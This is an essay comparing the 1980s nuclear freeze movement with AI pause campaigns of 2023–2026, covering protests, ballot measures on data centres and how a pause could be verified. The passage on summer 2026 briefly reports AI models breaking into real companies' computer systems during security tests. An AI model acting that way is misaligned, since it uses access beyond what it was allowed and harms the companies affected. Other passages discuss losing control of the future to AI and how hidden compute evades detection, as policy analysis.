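The movement did not give Reagan the idea of abolishing nuclear weapons, though it may have led him to pursue it sooner. Knopf suggests that the freeze "helped tease out a latent streak of anti-nuclear sentiment" in him, which fits the evidence better than the view that protest converted him or that he ignored it completely. Reagan's own beliefs explain Reykjavik, where he went much further than his advisers or allies wanted, better than the movement does.

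Gorbachev also had his own reasons. He thought the arms race was dangerous and was ruining the Soviet economy. Svetlana Savranskaya and Thomas Blanton, in another chapter of the same book, add a military reason that was older than the freeze. Soviet plans for a war in Europe required troops to advance 150 kilometres a day. Studies for the General Staff in 1968 and 1972 found that troops could not advance even 50 kilometres a day on a nuclear battlefield, and that most would die of radiation poisoning. Using nuclear weapons would therefore forfeit the Soviet advantage in conventional forces.

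Those doubts lay behind the abolition plan of January 1986. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev and a small group of General Staff experts, rather than Gorbachev's reformist advisers, wrote it with help from a senior diplomat. This complicates Wittner's argument, because the Soviet proposal that sounded most like the peace movement came from the armed forces. However, Gorbachev later gave up more than Akhromeyev had intended, including the Oka, one of the army's most advanced missiles. Military reasoning does not explain those concessions, so other influences on Gorbachev may have shaped them.

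The remaining rival explanation is that Western strength forced Moscow to give way. The Pershing II is the best example, since it could reach Soviet targets in under 15 minutes. While preparing for Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev told colleagues that it was like a gun pressed to their temple, and he used a similar image in his memoirs. The private remark is good evidence that the missiles worried him.

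The evidence that deploying new American missiles in Europe produced a settlement is weaker. When the first Pershing IIs arrived in 1983, the Soviet negotiators walked out, and the deadlock lasted until Gorbachev came to power. Fischer says the Reagan administration wrongly assumed it had to force the Soviet Union to negotiate, when Soviet leaders already wanted to end the arms race. In her view, the build-up and SDI even helped Soviet hardliners resist Gorbachev's reforms.

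### Who wanted zero

The INF Treaty is the best test of these explanations because the history of its central idea, no missiles on either side, can be traced. Cortright remembers Europeans in London and Bonn carrying placards that read "no to Cruise and Pershing, no to SS-20", and he argues that NATO ended up enacting the protesters' zero option. The West German government had also pressed for zero, and the historian Ronald Granieri, in the volume by Gassert and colleagues, writes that the Pentagon borrowed the idea from the Europeans. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, argued for it in October 1981, and Reagan announced it a month later.

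A sceptic can reply that the Pentagon wanted the zero option because Richard Perle expected Moscow to refuse it. Haig opposed the proposal because he thought nobody could negotiate on that basis. The protesters were not satisfied either, and E. P. Thompson answered Reagan's offer with "yes, but MORE".

But the Pentagon's motives also support the case that the protests had influence. Weinberger wanted a bold plan "to capture world opinion", and he would hardly have needed one if Europeans had been content. For *Beyond two-level games*, Knopf (1993) interviewed 23 American officials about arms control, and 17 brought up the European missiles or European pressure without being asked. He argues that the protests worked partly through allied governments and partly by strengthening one side of the debate inside the Reagan administration. In 1983 a Defense Department paper warned against dropping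 the "zero" proposal because European opponents of the missiles now had a stake in the talks: "abandon 'zero' and their interest will diminish sharply."

The Soviet Union accepted the offer only after dropping two conditions. In 1986 Gorbachev stopped insisting that British and French missiles count in the agreement, and on 28 February 1987 he stopped making a missile treaty depend on limits to SDI. Soviet experts had told him that SDI would not work in the foreseeable future, his advisers thought linking the two was blocking all progress, and two summits had made the Americans seem less threatening. By then the Soviet military had its own version of the zero proposal, and the people who wrote it, like Perle, had not expected the other side to accept.

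Reagan needed an agreement too. In late 1986 Americans learned that his officials had been secretly selling arms to Iran and using the proceeds to fund rebels in Nicaragua, and Granieri thinks the weakened president urgently wanted a success. The American peace movement, which was busy merging its two largest organisations, contributed little to any of this.

Public opinion still mattered in Europe, where several governments disliked the treaty even though they had asked for it. Western leaders had adopted the zero option in 1981 partly to answer protesters, and by 1987 they could not back out of it. In February 1987 the British foreign secretary, Geoffrey Howe, told his West German counterpart that he had reservations about it, but NATO's 1979 decision ruled out rejecting it. Margaret Thatcher came out in favour in May, with an election due in June. Helmut Kohl, the West German chancellor,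 found that neither the public nor Washington would back his objections.

The strongest argument against the movements is that they tried to keep the Pershing IIs out of Europe. If they had succeeded in 1983, or if a freeze had taken effect that year, the United States would have had no Pershing IIs in Europe to trade for Gorbachev's SS-20s. The reply is that without the protests NATO might never have offered to give up its missiles. The British government, for one, wanted new missiles and regarded arms control, in the historian Oliver Barton's words, as "the price, not the prize".

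Both arguments seem right, so the treaty probably depended on both the protests and the deployment they failed to stop. The German Greens were unsure whether they had won. Cortright found them glum about the treaty at a conference in 1987 and told them to celebrate it as their own victory.

The credit belongs mostly to Europeans, however. Reagan proposed the zero option four months before the freeze reached Congress, so there is little evidence that the American movement shaped the treaty's terms. The treaty also needed little help from peace groups to pass the Senate, which approved it 93 to 5 in May 1988. Its main opponents were conservatives, including the magazine *National Review*, which had called it "Reagan's Suicide Pact" on its cover.

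### Money for missiles and tests

The movement had a more direct effect on spending. Cortright describes dozens of votes on the MX missile in which lobbyists in Washington worked with activists in members' home districts. The coalition against the missile included ranchers, taxpayers' groups, Native American communities and the Mormon church. It lost many of the votes, but Congress halved the planned force and then, in 1985, limited it to 50 missiles. Lobbying explains only part of the cut, since the missile also had basing problems.

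Some members of Congress used the pressure to bargain with the White House. After Congress rejected an MX plan in late 1982, Representative Al Gore, Senator William Cohen and others offered to support the missile if Reagan negotiated more seriously. By late 1983 he had accepted their proposals for a more flexible negotiating position. Disarmament groups hated this deal because it traded away votes against the weapon they most wanted to stop. But it is good evidence that a budget fight could affect diplomacy.

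The clearest success was the end of American nuclear testing. It grew out of a strategy called the "quick freeze", which Cortright traces to the freeze campaign's 1985 national conference. Activists planned to get Congress to use its control of spending to halt nuclear weapons development, and they made testing the priority. Edward Markey, who had introduced the original freeze resolution in the House, sponsored the testing measure that the House passed in August 1986. The House passed similar measures in 1987 and 1988, but the Senate refused each time. Meanwhile, protesters kept trespassing at the Nevada Test Site, where police arrested more than 13,000 people between 1985 and 1988, including Cortright.

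Oregon Peaceworks, one of the strongest state groups in the freeze campaign, persuaded a local legislator, Mike Kopetski, to run for Congress and took him to the test site. He lost narrowly in 1988 and won in 1990. The following autumn he introduced a bill to halt nuclear testing for one year, and it passed the House easily.

In the Senate, Mark Hatfield and the Democratic leader George Mitchell won over James Exon, a hawkish Democrat from Nebraska, with a revised version. It stopped tests for nine months, banned them after 1996 and directed the government to negotiate a test-ban treaty. The Senate approved it 68 to 26. President George H. W. Bush opposed the measure, but its sponsors had attached it to a spending bill that included $500 million for a particle collider in Texas, his home state. He signed the bill on 2 October 1992.

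In this case, the same people and organisations can be traced from the freeze campaign to a law that stopped US nuclear testing, which the Call had asked both countries to halt. The end of the Cold War also helped. The Soviet Union carried out its last test in October 1990 and dissolved at the end of 1991. Activists had kept a bill to stop testing alive, and in 1992 the Senate, which had blocked the idea since 1986, agreed to it.

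The law required negotiations, which produced the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. The Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48, and it has never entered into force. But von Hippel and colleagues write that every nuclear-armed country except North Korea has complied with it since 1998.

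## Campaigns to pause AI, 2023–2026

In March 2023, almost forty years after the House voted for a nuclear freeze, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The institute is an American non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that month. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every major developer, and they called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly.

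The signatories said they were not asking for a halt to AI development in general. Companies could keep improving and selling any system up to the level of GPT-4, and would use the six months to agree on safety rules that outside experts could audit.

More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. No leading company paused, and Musk announced his own AI company in July. The letter also divided people who were worried about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about superhuman AI for two decades, refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short. Timnit Gebru and other researchers who study the present harms of AI objected that the letter focused on imagined future systems and neglected what companies were already doing to workers and the public.

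In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit. The statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no particular policy, so they could sign it and continue training larger models.

### PauseAI

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI that spring to campaign publicly for the pause the letter had requested. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, dates the group's first protest to May 2023, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, during an event with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Members protested again in November at Bletchley Park in England, where governments were holding the first AI Safety Summit.

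PauseAI wants a worldwide pause on training the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. Its *Theory of Change* explains that the pause has to be international because companies and countries expect large rewards for having the best system, so even those who understand the risks have strong reasons not to stop alone.

PauseAI says it has had $600,000 in total since 2023. Freeze Voter raised nearly six times as much for the 1984 election alone, without adjusting for inflation. With its $600,000, PauseAI organised in over 15 countries and attracted thousands of supporters and volunteers. At a conference it held in the European Parliament, a member of the parliament told the organisers that she agreed with them but could not act without public support.

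### A statement, a declaration and some small marches

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform people at essentially every intellectual task. The ban would last until there was strong public support for development and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. More than 100,000 people signed, including Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon.

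The statement's demand was stricter than that of the 2023 open letter because it set no date for development to resume. But it was easier for companies to accept. The letter would have stopped the next round of training, whereas the statement concerned a future kind of system, so a company could keep building stronger models while denying that any of them was superintelligent.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March 2026, was an appeal to keep people in charge of AI. Forty-two organisations endorsed it, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Progressive Democrats of America, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and PauseAI. The freeze campaign won support from similar kinds of organisations in 1981 and 1982. Many of them endorsed the same four-page proposal, whereas the declaration's main aim is much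 broader than a pause.

The marches were tiny by comparison. About 300 people marched in London in February 2026. On 21 March protesters gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco to call for a pause. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gave its name to a planned march on Washington. Only just over 1,000 people had committed to attend when *ai safety needs a different kind of movement* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with people who work on AI risk. Its author complained that almost no major AI safety organisation had tried activism or building coalitions. Until recently, the author had known of only one exception, PauseAI.

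### August and September 2026

That summer several AI models broke into real companies' computer systems during security tests. WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), a petition launched in August, begins its case with a break-in by a Meta model. The petitioners asked the European Union to make companies prove that their most powerful systems were safe before building or releasing them, and to stop work on systems with dangerous capabilities until someone could guarantee their safety. They also wanted Europe to lead efforts towards an international pause until governments had drafted a global treaty.

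In early September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Over the next ten days or so, employees of the leading AI companies began bluntly warning the public. Leo Gao, who works on safety at OpenAI, wrote that AI might kill everyone and that "we need to slow down". Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent.

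Their chief executives followed. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote on 12 September that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models, and two days later Altman warned that people could lose control of the future to AI. According to Fight for the Future's *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), the executives were calling for a "pause". As the title suggests, the digital rights group thought the public should believe the warning without trusting the people who gave it.

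*Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026), published on 25 September, drew lessons for AI from the nuclear freeze movement. By then, campaigners for an AI pause were using the word "freeze".

### The walkout of 20 October

Irreplaceable did the most to spread the word. Climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national unions had launched the group in August. It has three aims, which it calls "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown". The first two are about who controls AI and who profits from it. The third is to prevent the development of systems that threaten humanity's existence.

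Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* runs from 2026 to 2030. In the first year, organisers want to recruit people who are already angry about data centres, electricity bills, layoffs and what AI is doing to children. They would assemble a coalition in 2027, press every candidate in 2028, and in 2029 push a new president and Congress to act within a hundred days. Irreplaceable demands a freeze "now", but it is planning for binding regulations by 1 January 2030, more than three years later. Forsberg and Sommaripa also gave themselves four years and left elections until late in their plan.

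The group called a national walkout for Tuesday 20 October under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* explicitly compared the walkout with the nuclear freeze movement. It said that a million people filled Central Park in 1982, after which "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink", and that it was now a new generation's turn to walk out. This account exaggerates the precedent. A safer estimate for the rally is 750,000, and it took place on a Saturday, so few people can have left work or school to attend. The superpowers did not sign a major arms agreement until five and a half years later.

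Eighteen organisations had joined as partners when the page was first collecting sign-ups, and Irreplaceable later listed 22. They included National Nurses United, the Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement, Food & Water Watch, Public Citizen and several youth groups. Only three of the 22, Evitable, Public Citizen and UltraViolet, had also endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which called for keeping humans in charge. None of the declaration's religious or conservative endorsers was on the list, so the freeze coalition was politically narrower than the declaration's.

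News reports described the demand differently. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) reported that students wanted a national freeze and more public oversight. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) described a pause to give the public and Congress time to set rules. News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported that participants wanted stronger regulation, which would not necessarily require stopping anything. "Freeze AI" does not specify which systems would be covered or for how long, whereas Forsberg's Call listed what each country would have to stop.

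KQED reported rallies in 50 cities and on college campuses. About two dozen people came to the rally outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, where the signs included "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers". At SUNY Purchase, a state college north of New York City, dozens of students took part. One worried about losing entry-level programming jobs, and another thought students were forgetting how to write an essay. If the rallies had drawn an average of 100 people, more than attended either of these, the total would have been about 5,000.

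### Forty votes out of 41

Two weeks later, on 3 November, opponents of data centres had a much bigger success. Data centres are warehouses of computers that companies use to train and run AI systems, among other things. Voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures about them. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) found that voters took the restrictive side in 40, approving 27 measures against data centres and rejecting 13 in favour of them.

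| Type of measure | Number | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Approved |
| Partial ban | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine | Approved |
| Zoning rules | 2 | Ohio | Approved |
| Non-binding statement against data centres | 2 | Illinois | Approved |
| Voter approval for large projects | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin | Approved |
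| Financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Ohio | Approved |
| Non-binding statement in favour of data centres | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio | Rejected |
| Permission to build on particular land | 5 | Ohio (4), Nevada | Rejected |
| Terms for talks with a developer | 1 | Ohio | Rejected |
| Extra review of industrial projects | 1 | North Dakota | Rejected |

The industry won only the last of these, in Harwood, North Dakota. Many of the partial bans cover only large sites. For example, four Ohio communities banned data centres using more than 25 megawatts (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

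Most of the ballot measures on data centres had legal force, unlike the freeze referendums of 1982, which could only advise the federal government. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that residents of Piqua, Ohio, also voted to recall the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed Meta's planned $1 billion data centre there.

### Did these voters want to pause AI?

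In *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026), David Krueger, a professor of AI at the University of Montreal, argued that people objected to higher power bills and nearby server farms but also wanted "a pause on AI development itself". Krueger is also a campaigner and founded Evitable, one of the walkout's partners.

None of the types of ballot measure in Ballotpedia's count concerns AI development. A ban on data centres applies whether the computers inside are training a new AI model or storing hospital records. The measure in Grove City, Ohio, also applies to other kinds of development. It requires a vote on any project that covers more than 50 acres, needs more than 20 megawatts of power, or needs more than half a million gallons of water a day.

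The reasons voters gave were also mostly local. Trapnell lists water and electricity demand, noise, land use and pressure on the grid. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over utility costs and pollution, and a fight that Black environmental organisers had been waging for years. A resident with these complaints might not object if the company built the same data centre, and trained the same model, in another state.

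Krueger's other electoral evidence has similar problems. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa campaigned on a data-centre moratorium and unseated Governor Greg Abbott. But Stanciuc reports that the moratorium would last only until Texas passed laws on water, electricity, air and property rights, which suggests it was meant to address those concerns rather than to pause AI. Democrats were also winning almost everywhere that day. By 5 November they had gained a net 262 state legislative seats, according to Bonatesta, so the swing to her party would have helped Hinojosa even without the issue.

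In Krueger's defence, a town cannot pause AI, so voters who wanted a pause could only vote against data centres. Some of them must have done so. But the result would have been much the same if nobody had been thinking about the dangers of AI models, so his claim has to rest on opinion polls. He cites several, including one in which 70 per cent of Democrats wanted American companies to pause on their own until Congress acted. Polls are the right kind of evidence for what people would accept, but they don't show that voters were thinking of a pause when they voted on a data centre.

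Voters' motives for restricting data centres may matter less to AI companies than the effects. Stanciuc reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centres have about 45 per cent of planned American capacity. If those states stopped construction, training would become slower and more expensive.

Krueger does not think a moratorium on data centres is enough. He wants an "immediate, indefinite, and international moratorium" on AI development, and in a paper with a team of 26 researchers he proposes enforcing it through computer chips. Current AI chips can both train new models and run existing ones. Manufacturers would stop making them and instead make chips that could only run approved models, so stolen or smuggled chips could not be used to train more powerful ones. To cheat, a government would have to hide large numbers of the old chips or secretly make more. His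 team calculates that governments could locate and control more than 99.9 per cent of existing chips.

### A campaign modelled on the freeze

On 30 November the news site Semafor reported that a group seeking to freeze AI development was starting a new campaign modelled on the nuclear freeze. *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement* (Rothman, 2026), published the next day in the conservative *National Review*, criticised that choice of precedent. Irreplaceable had already taken the same approach in October, but the new campaign launched after the midterms, when politicians were looking for explanations of the data-centre votes.

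By then, "pause" and "freeze" covered a wide range of proposals:

| Campaign | What would stop | When it could resume |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months |
| PauseAI, from 2023 | Training of the most powerful general AI systems, worldwide | Once people can build them safely and control them democratically |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | After scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
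| WeMove Europe, August 2026 | Development of the most powerful AI | Once there is a draft global treaty |
| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | Superintelligence, and for a time all advanced development | Only the wider pause is temporary |
| Irreplaceable, October 2026 | "AI" | In KQED's account, once the public and Congress have set rules |
| Krueger, November 2026 | AI development worldwide, and production of chips for training | No set date |

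The freeze coalition also included people who wanted different things, but from 1981 they could all cite the same text. The AI campaigns have no such text. Someone who supports the first demand in the table could oppose the last without contradiction.

### Support, salience, coverage and mobilisation

Public opinion seems to favour the campaigns. Krueger writes that a pause is now the preferred policy of Americans across the political spectrum, and that most would even support American companies pausing on their own until Congress acts. Support for such a unilateral pause was 70 per cent among Democrats, close to the 72 per cent of all Americans who favoured a nuclear freeze in 1983, although the freeze polls asked about a halt by both the United States and the Soviet Union.

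Other polls measured support for something milder or different. Stanciuc mentions some in which voters in Iowa and Ohio put AI safety ahead of the AI race, but voters could hold that view and want only better regulation. Trapnell reports a Bowling Green State University poll in which 71 per cent of people in Ohio supported a temporary ban on new data centres, but, as with the ballot measures, that is a different policy from a pause on AI.

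AI became much more important to voters during 2026, at least when pollsters asked about it together with data centres. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026), published in March on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, predicted that AI would become a major election issue. But it found that arguments pitting humans against machines, such as those about losing jobs or dignity, had "limited political salience", and suggested that a populist case against powerful institutions suited American politics better. Stanciuc reports that in November, 56 per cent of voters in an NBC News exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

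That is a striking number next to the roughly 16 per cent who had the freeze in mind in 1984. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because a voter can call several issues major factors, and the question would count someone who cared only about an electricity bill. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports that voters in NBC's exit polls were most concerned with economics. In the same polls, 76 per cent said they would oppose a new data centre in their own community, and *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) also found big majorities against. Neither question was about whether companies should stop training more powerful models.

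Candidates acted as if they could lose an election over data centres. Abbott told the Texas environmental regulator to halt data-centre permits six weeks before he lost. Kelly Ayotte, the Republican governor of New Hampshire, adopted the call for a moratorium in September and won. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling his opponent "the face of data centers". There is much less evidence that candidates changed their position on AI development because they feared losing.

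News coverage is harder to measure, as it was for the freeze. Reporting since 2023 has come in bursts, around the open letter, the Bletchley Park summit and the break-ins of summer 2026. The subject was covered widely that autumn, but the protests were a small part of the coverage. Local broadcasters such as Boston 25, News 12 and KQED covered the walkout. Stanciuc's article on the ballot measures draws on reporting by CNBC, Fortune, Semafor, NBC, Axios and *MIT Technology Review*. Even a precise count of stories about "AI" would be a poor measure of attention to the pause campaigns, because most of those stories would be about products, share prices or schools.

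The pause campaigns are weakest at mobilisation. Before the 1982 elections, the freeze had collected hundreds of thousands of signatures in California alone and filled Central Park. The AI campaigns had drawn 300 people in London and two dozen outside OpenAI. However, they do have a group of established organisations willing to endorse a demand within weeks, which the freeze took longer to build. The marches could grow quickly if the nurses' union and the climate groups brought their members, but they evidently did not bring many on 20 October.

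Other groups campaigned for weaker measures. More than two dozen organisations of the left and right asked the White House to publish its voluntary AI security framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). In October, the group Guardrails Action threatened politicians with "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulations (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). The following week, Gold reported that a conservative-led group, Humans First, wanted stronger guardrails along with export controls and visa restrictions (2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Politicians responding to public worry about AI can therefore choose from many demands that fall short of a pause.

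### How the president, the companies and Congress responded

President Donald Trump had set a permissive AI policy well before the autumn of 2026. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, he revoked an order by Joe Biden that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

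His White House did have a security framework for AI, but it was voluntary, and officials had not published it when the left-right coalition wrote to them in September 2026, Gold reported. Companies could therefore ignore it, and outsiders could not check whether they were following it.

The companies' leaders had asked for restraint, though Amodei's call for a slower pace fell short of what most of the campaigns wanted. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and resigned from Anthropic, was harsher, writing on 8 September that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Irreplaceable quoted these statements on its walkout page and accused the people building AI of "racing ahead anyway".

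An executive can sincerely want every company to slow down and still carry on, because a company that stops alone may lose its place to a rival. A chief executive's warning is therefore weak evidence that the company will do anything differently.

Some Democrats in Congress took up the warnings. Senator Chris Murphy wrote on 9 September that the companies were in "a blind race to build a death machine first", and that the problem was easy to solve. Stanciuc reports that after the midterms Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, predicted that people would look back on the revolt against data centres as "the early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake".

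Representative Yassamin Ansari said that a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence should top her party's agenda "on day one". The Sanders–Casar bill would do both, but Krueger himself says many people dismissed it in September as a messaging exercise. He thinks the new Congress of 2027 may debate how to pause AI rather than whether to.

Any such bill would also need either Trump's signature, which is unlikely given his record, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. Irreplaceable plans to make its main push for legislation in 2029, under a new president.

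## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

In September 2026 Lovely argued that people who want to stop companies from replacing humans with machines do not have to "reinvent the wheel", because the freeze movement already showed how to organise. He thinks the movement grew because its demand was simple, ambitious and bilateral. He also admires its coalition, which brought together retired admirals, Hollywood celebrities, labour unions and people who wanted a balanced budget.

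The votes of 1982 support Lovely on how to win a majority, but they are weaker evidence on how to get a policy adopted. He also writes that Reagan's militarism inspired the coalition, which suggests that it depended partly on who was president, something campaigners cannot choose.

Rothman, writing in December, called people who want to freeze AI the technology's "most dogmatic opponents". He cited the conservative columnist Charles Krauthammer, who had dismissed the nuclear freeze as "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Krauthammer was criticising the policy, whereas Lovely is mostly praising the organising, so both could be right. Krauthammer's objection matters more to campaigners who want the halt itself than to those who want to push governments into negotiating, as many supporters of the nuclear freeze did.

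Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, tried to quantify the movement's influence. He was answering Mustafa Suleyman's claim in *The Coming Wave* that societies have never held back a general-purpose technology for long. Harrison looked for technologies with backers and reasons for restraint similar to AI's, and spent two to four hours researching each case. He thought electricity and the printing press were poor comparisons because individual inventors had developed them without giant companies or an arms race.

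Harrison estimated that protest made Reagan's change of course 20 to 40 percentage points more likely, and the later treaties 5 to 15 points more likely. If Reagan had an even chance of changing course anyway, the movement would have raised it to between 70 and 90 per cent. These are one person's judgements after a few hours' reading, and Harrison disclosed that he had joined several AI protests. He also got some of the history wrong. Reagan never moved towards a freeze, and he said "I'm with you" about six months before, not after, he accused foreigners of manipulating the movement. But Harrison's estimate of a larger effect on Reagan's conduct than on the treaties agrees with Knopf's finding that protesters affect whether governments negotiate more than what they sign.

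Harrison originally calculated the effect of protests by subtracting the chance of success without them from 100 per cent. Jobst Heitzig, a reader, pointed out that this assumes protest made success certain. If an event had a 70 per cent chance anyway and protests raised it to 80, the formula would credit them with 30 points instead of 10. Harrison changed the definition, but any estimates he didn't revise would be too high. Another reader, Jamie Harris, still found the new wording confusing.

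A bigger problem is that Harrison looked for technologies where protest might have had influence, so his sample cannot show how often protest works. One reader worried about the opposite bias, since a technology that protesters stop early can look in hindsight as if it would have failed anyway.

### What a freeze would have to stop

"Freeze AI Now" is as simple as anything Forsberg wrote, but it does not define what would stop. Other campaigns make too many demands. The WeMove Europe petition makes six, including an international pause, legal liability for AI companies, and AI developed for the common good. A government could pass the liability law without slowing AI development. Forsberg's text let everyone see what Congress had changed when it weakened the freeze.

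Another difference is that a stored warhead does not become more powerful, whereas the same computer chips can produce stronger AI once researchers find better methods. Scher argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) that a lasting halt would have to cover algorithms and data as well as computing power. He cites a study which found that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two major models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had needed less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

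Forsberg had addressed a similar problem by proposing a ban on tests, since nobody would trust an untested warhead. Large training runs may play a similar role to weapons tests. Scher reports that many ideas succeed in small experiments but fail at scale, and that several of the most important innovations bring different benefits in large runs than in small ones. A ban on large runs would therefore leave researchers with many ideas they could not confirm. But as algorithms improve, smaller runs can reach the same level of ability, so the limit on run size would have to keep falling.

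Scher therefore considers restricting research itself, possibly with prison sentences. Opponents of an AI freeze could object that it would make some scientific work a crime. Nobody could make that objection to Forsberg's Call, which did not need to restrict research.

AI models also help to build their successors. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its systems in May 2026. A company that kept its existing models during a pause would keep much of its research workforce too. Scher notes that AI models that do research are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, though fewer people would object to monitoring the models.

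### Who would have to agree

Forsberg needed two governments to agree, and each controlled its own weapons factories. An AI pause would have to bind competing companies as well as rival states. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American companies and officials fear losing their lead to China, whose open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) are catching up.

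The old argument about parity is roughly reversed in the case of AI. Reagan rejected a freeze because he said the United States was behind, while today's American opponents of a pause do not want to give up a lead. China could object, as the Soviet Union did in 1964, that a freeze would lock it into second place. That is an inference, but Chinese observers are already suspicious of American motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed to reports that Anthropic had filed to go public only days before it raised the idea of a pause. The Reagan administration was just as suspicious when Moscow proposed a freeze.

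Competition law adds a difficulty that the superpowers never had. An article in Lawfare, a website about law and national security, argues that uncertainty over antitrust rules discourages AI companies from cooperating on safety, and that the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause. Governments could remove this obstacle by protecting such agreements. They could also order their own companies to stop, so a deal between the United States and China might cover most of the leading developers.

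### Checking a pause

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the checking of an AI agreement into three jobs: monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They expect the last to be the hardest.

New chips are the easiest to track, because very few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, three firms make the special memory those processors need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. *AI breakout time* adds that a $400 million purchase, roughly the price of one of those machines, is much easier to trace than a $40,000 one. Under a nuclear freeze, new weapons would have been harder to track than deployed ones, because monitors could count deployed missiles from space but could not easily see what went on in factories.

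For chips in known locations, Koopmanschap and Barten suggest using inspectors and tamper-proof cameras, and repeating some of the declared work to see whether the results match. If doubts remain, inspectors could cut the power. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes equipment meant to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model) and to record which chip did each piece of work, and when. Neither work addresses the hardest political problem, which is how the United States and China would check each other. Koopmanschap and Barten say they did not model this.

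Hidden data centres become harder to find as they get smaller:

| Computing power, in H100s | Electricity | What it looks like from outside | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 megawatts | Very large cooling equipment | Good, and hiding it would be difficult |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers on an unusually small building | Good, if nobody is hiding it |
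| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Much lower |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Very low |

The 10-megawatt cutoff comes from a single study. Its software recognised every larger data centre in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government trying to hide a site would make their job harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

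How much this matters depends on how many chips a dangerous model needs. According to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* (If Anyone Builds It), governments could probably find every relevant data centre as long as cutting-edge training takes more than 100,000 chips. Better algorithms will reduce the number needed. One of the draft agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a threshold far below what a satellite could pick out.

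Krueger and his colleagues are more optimistic and think governments could control more than 99.9 per cent of existing chips. From public records, the research group Epoch AI could trace only 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would still leave about a million unaccounted for. Even if Krueger's team is right, 0.1 per cent of the 20.2 million would be about 20,000 chips, enough for one site in the range that nobody can rule out.

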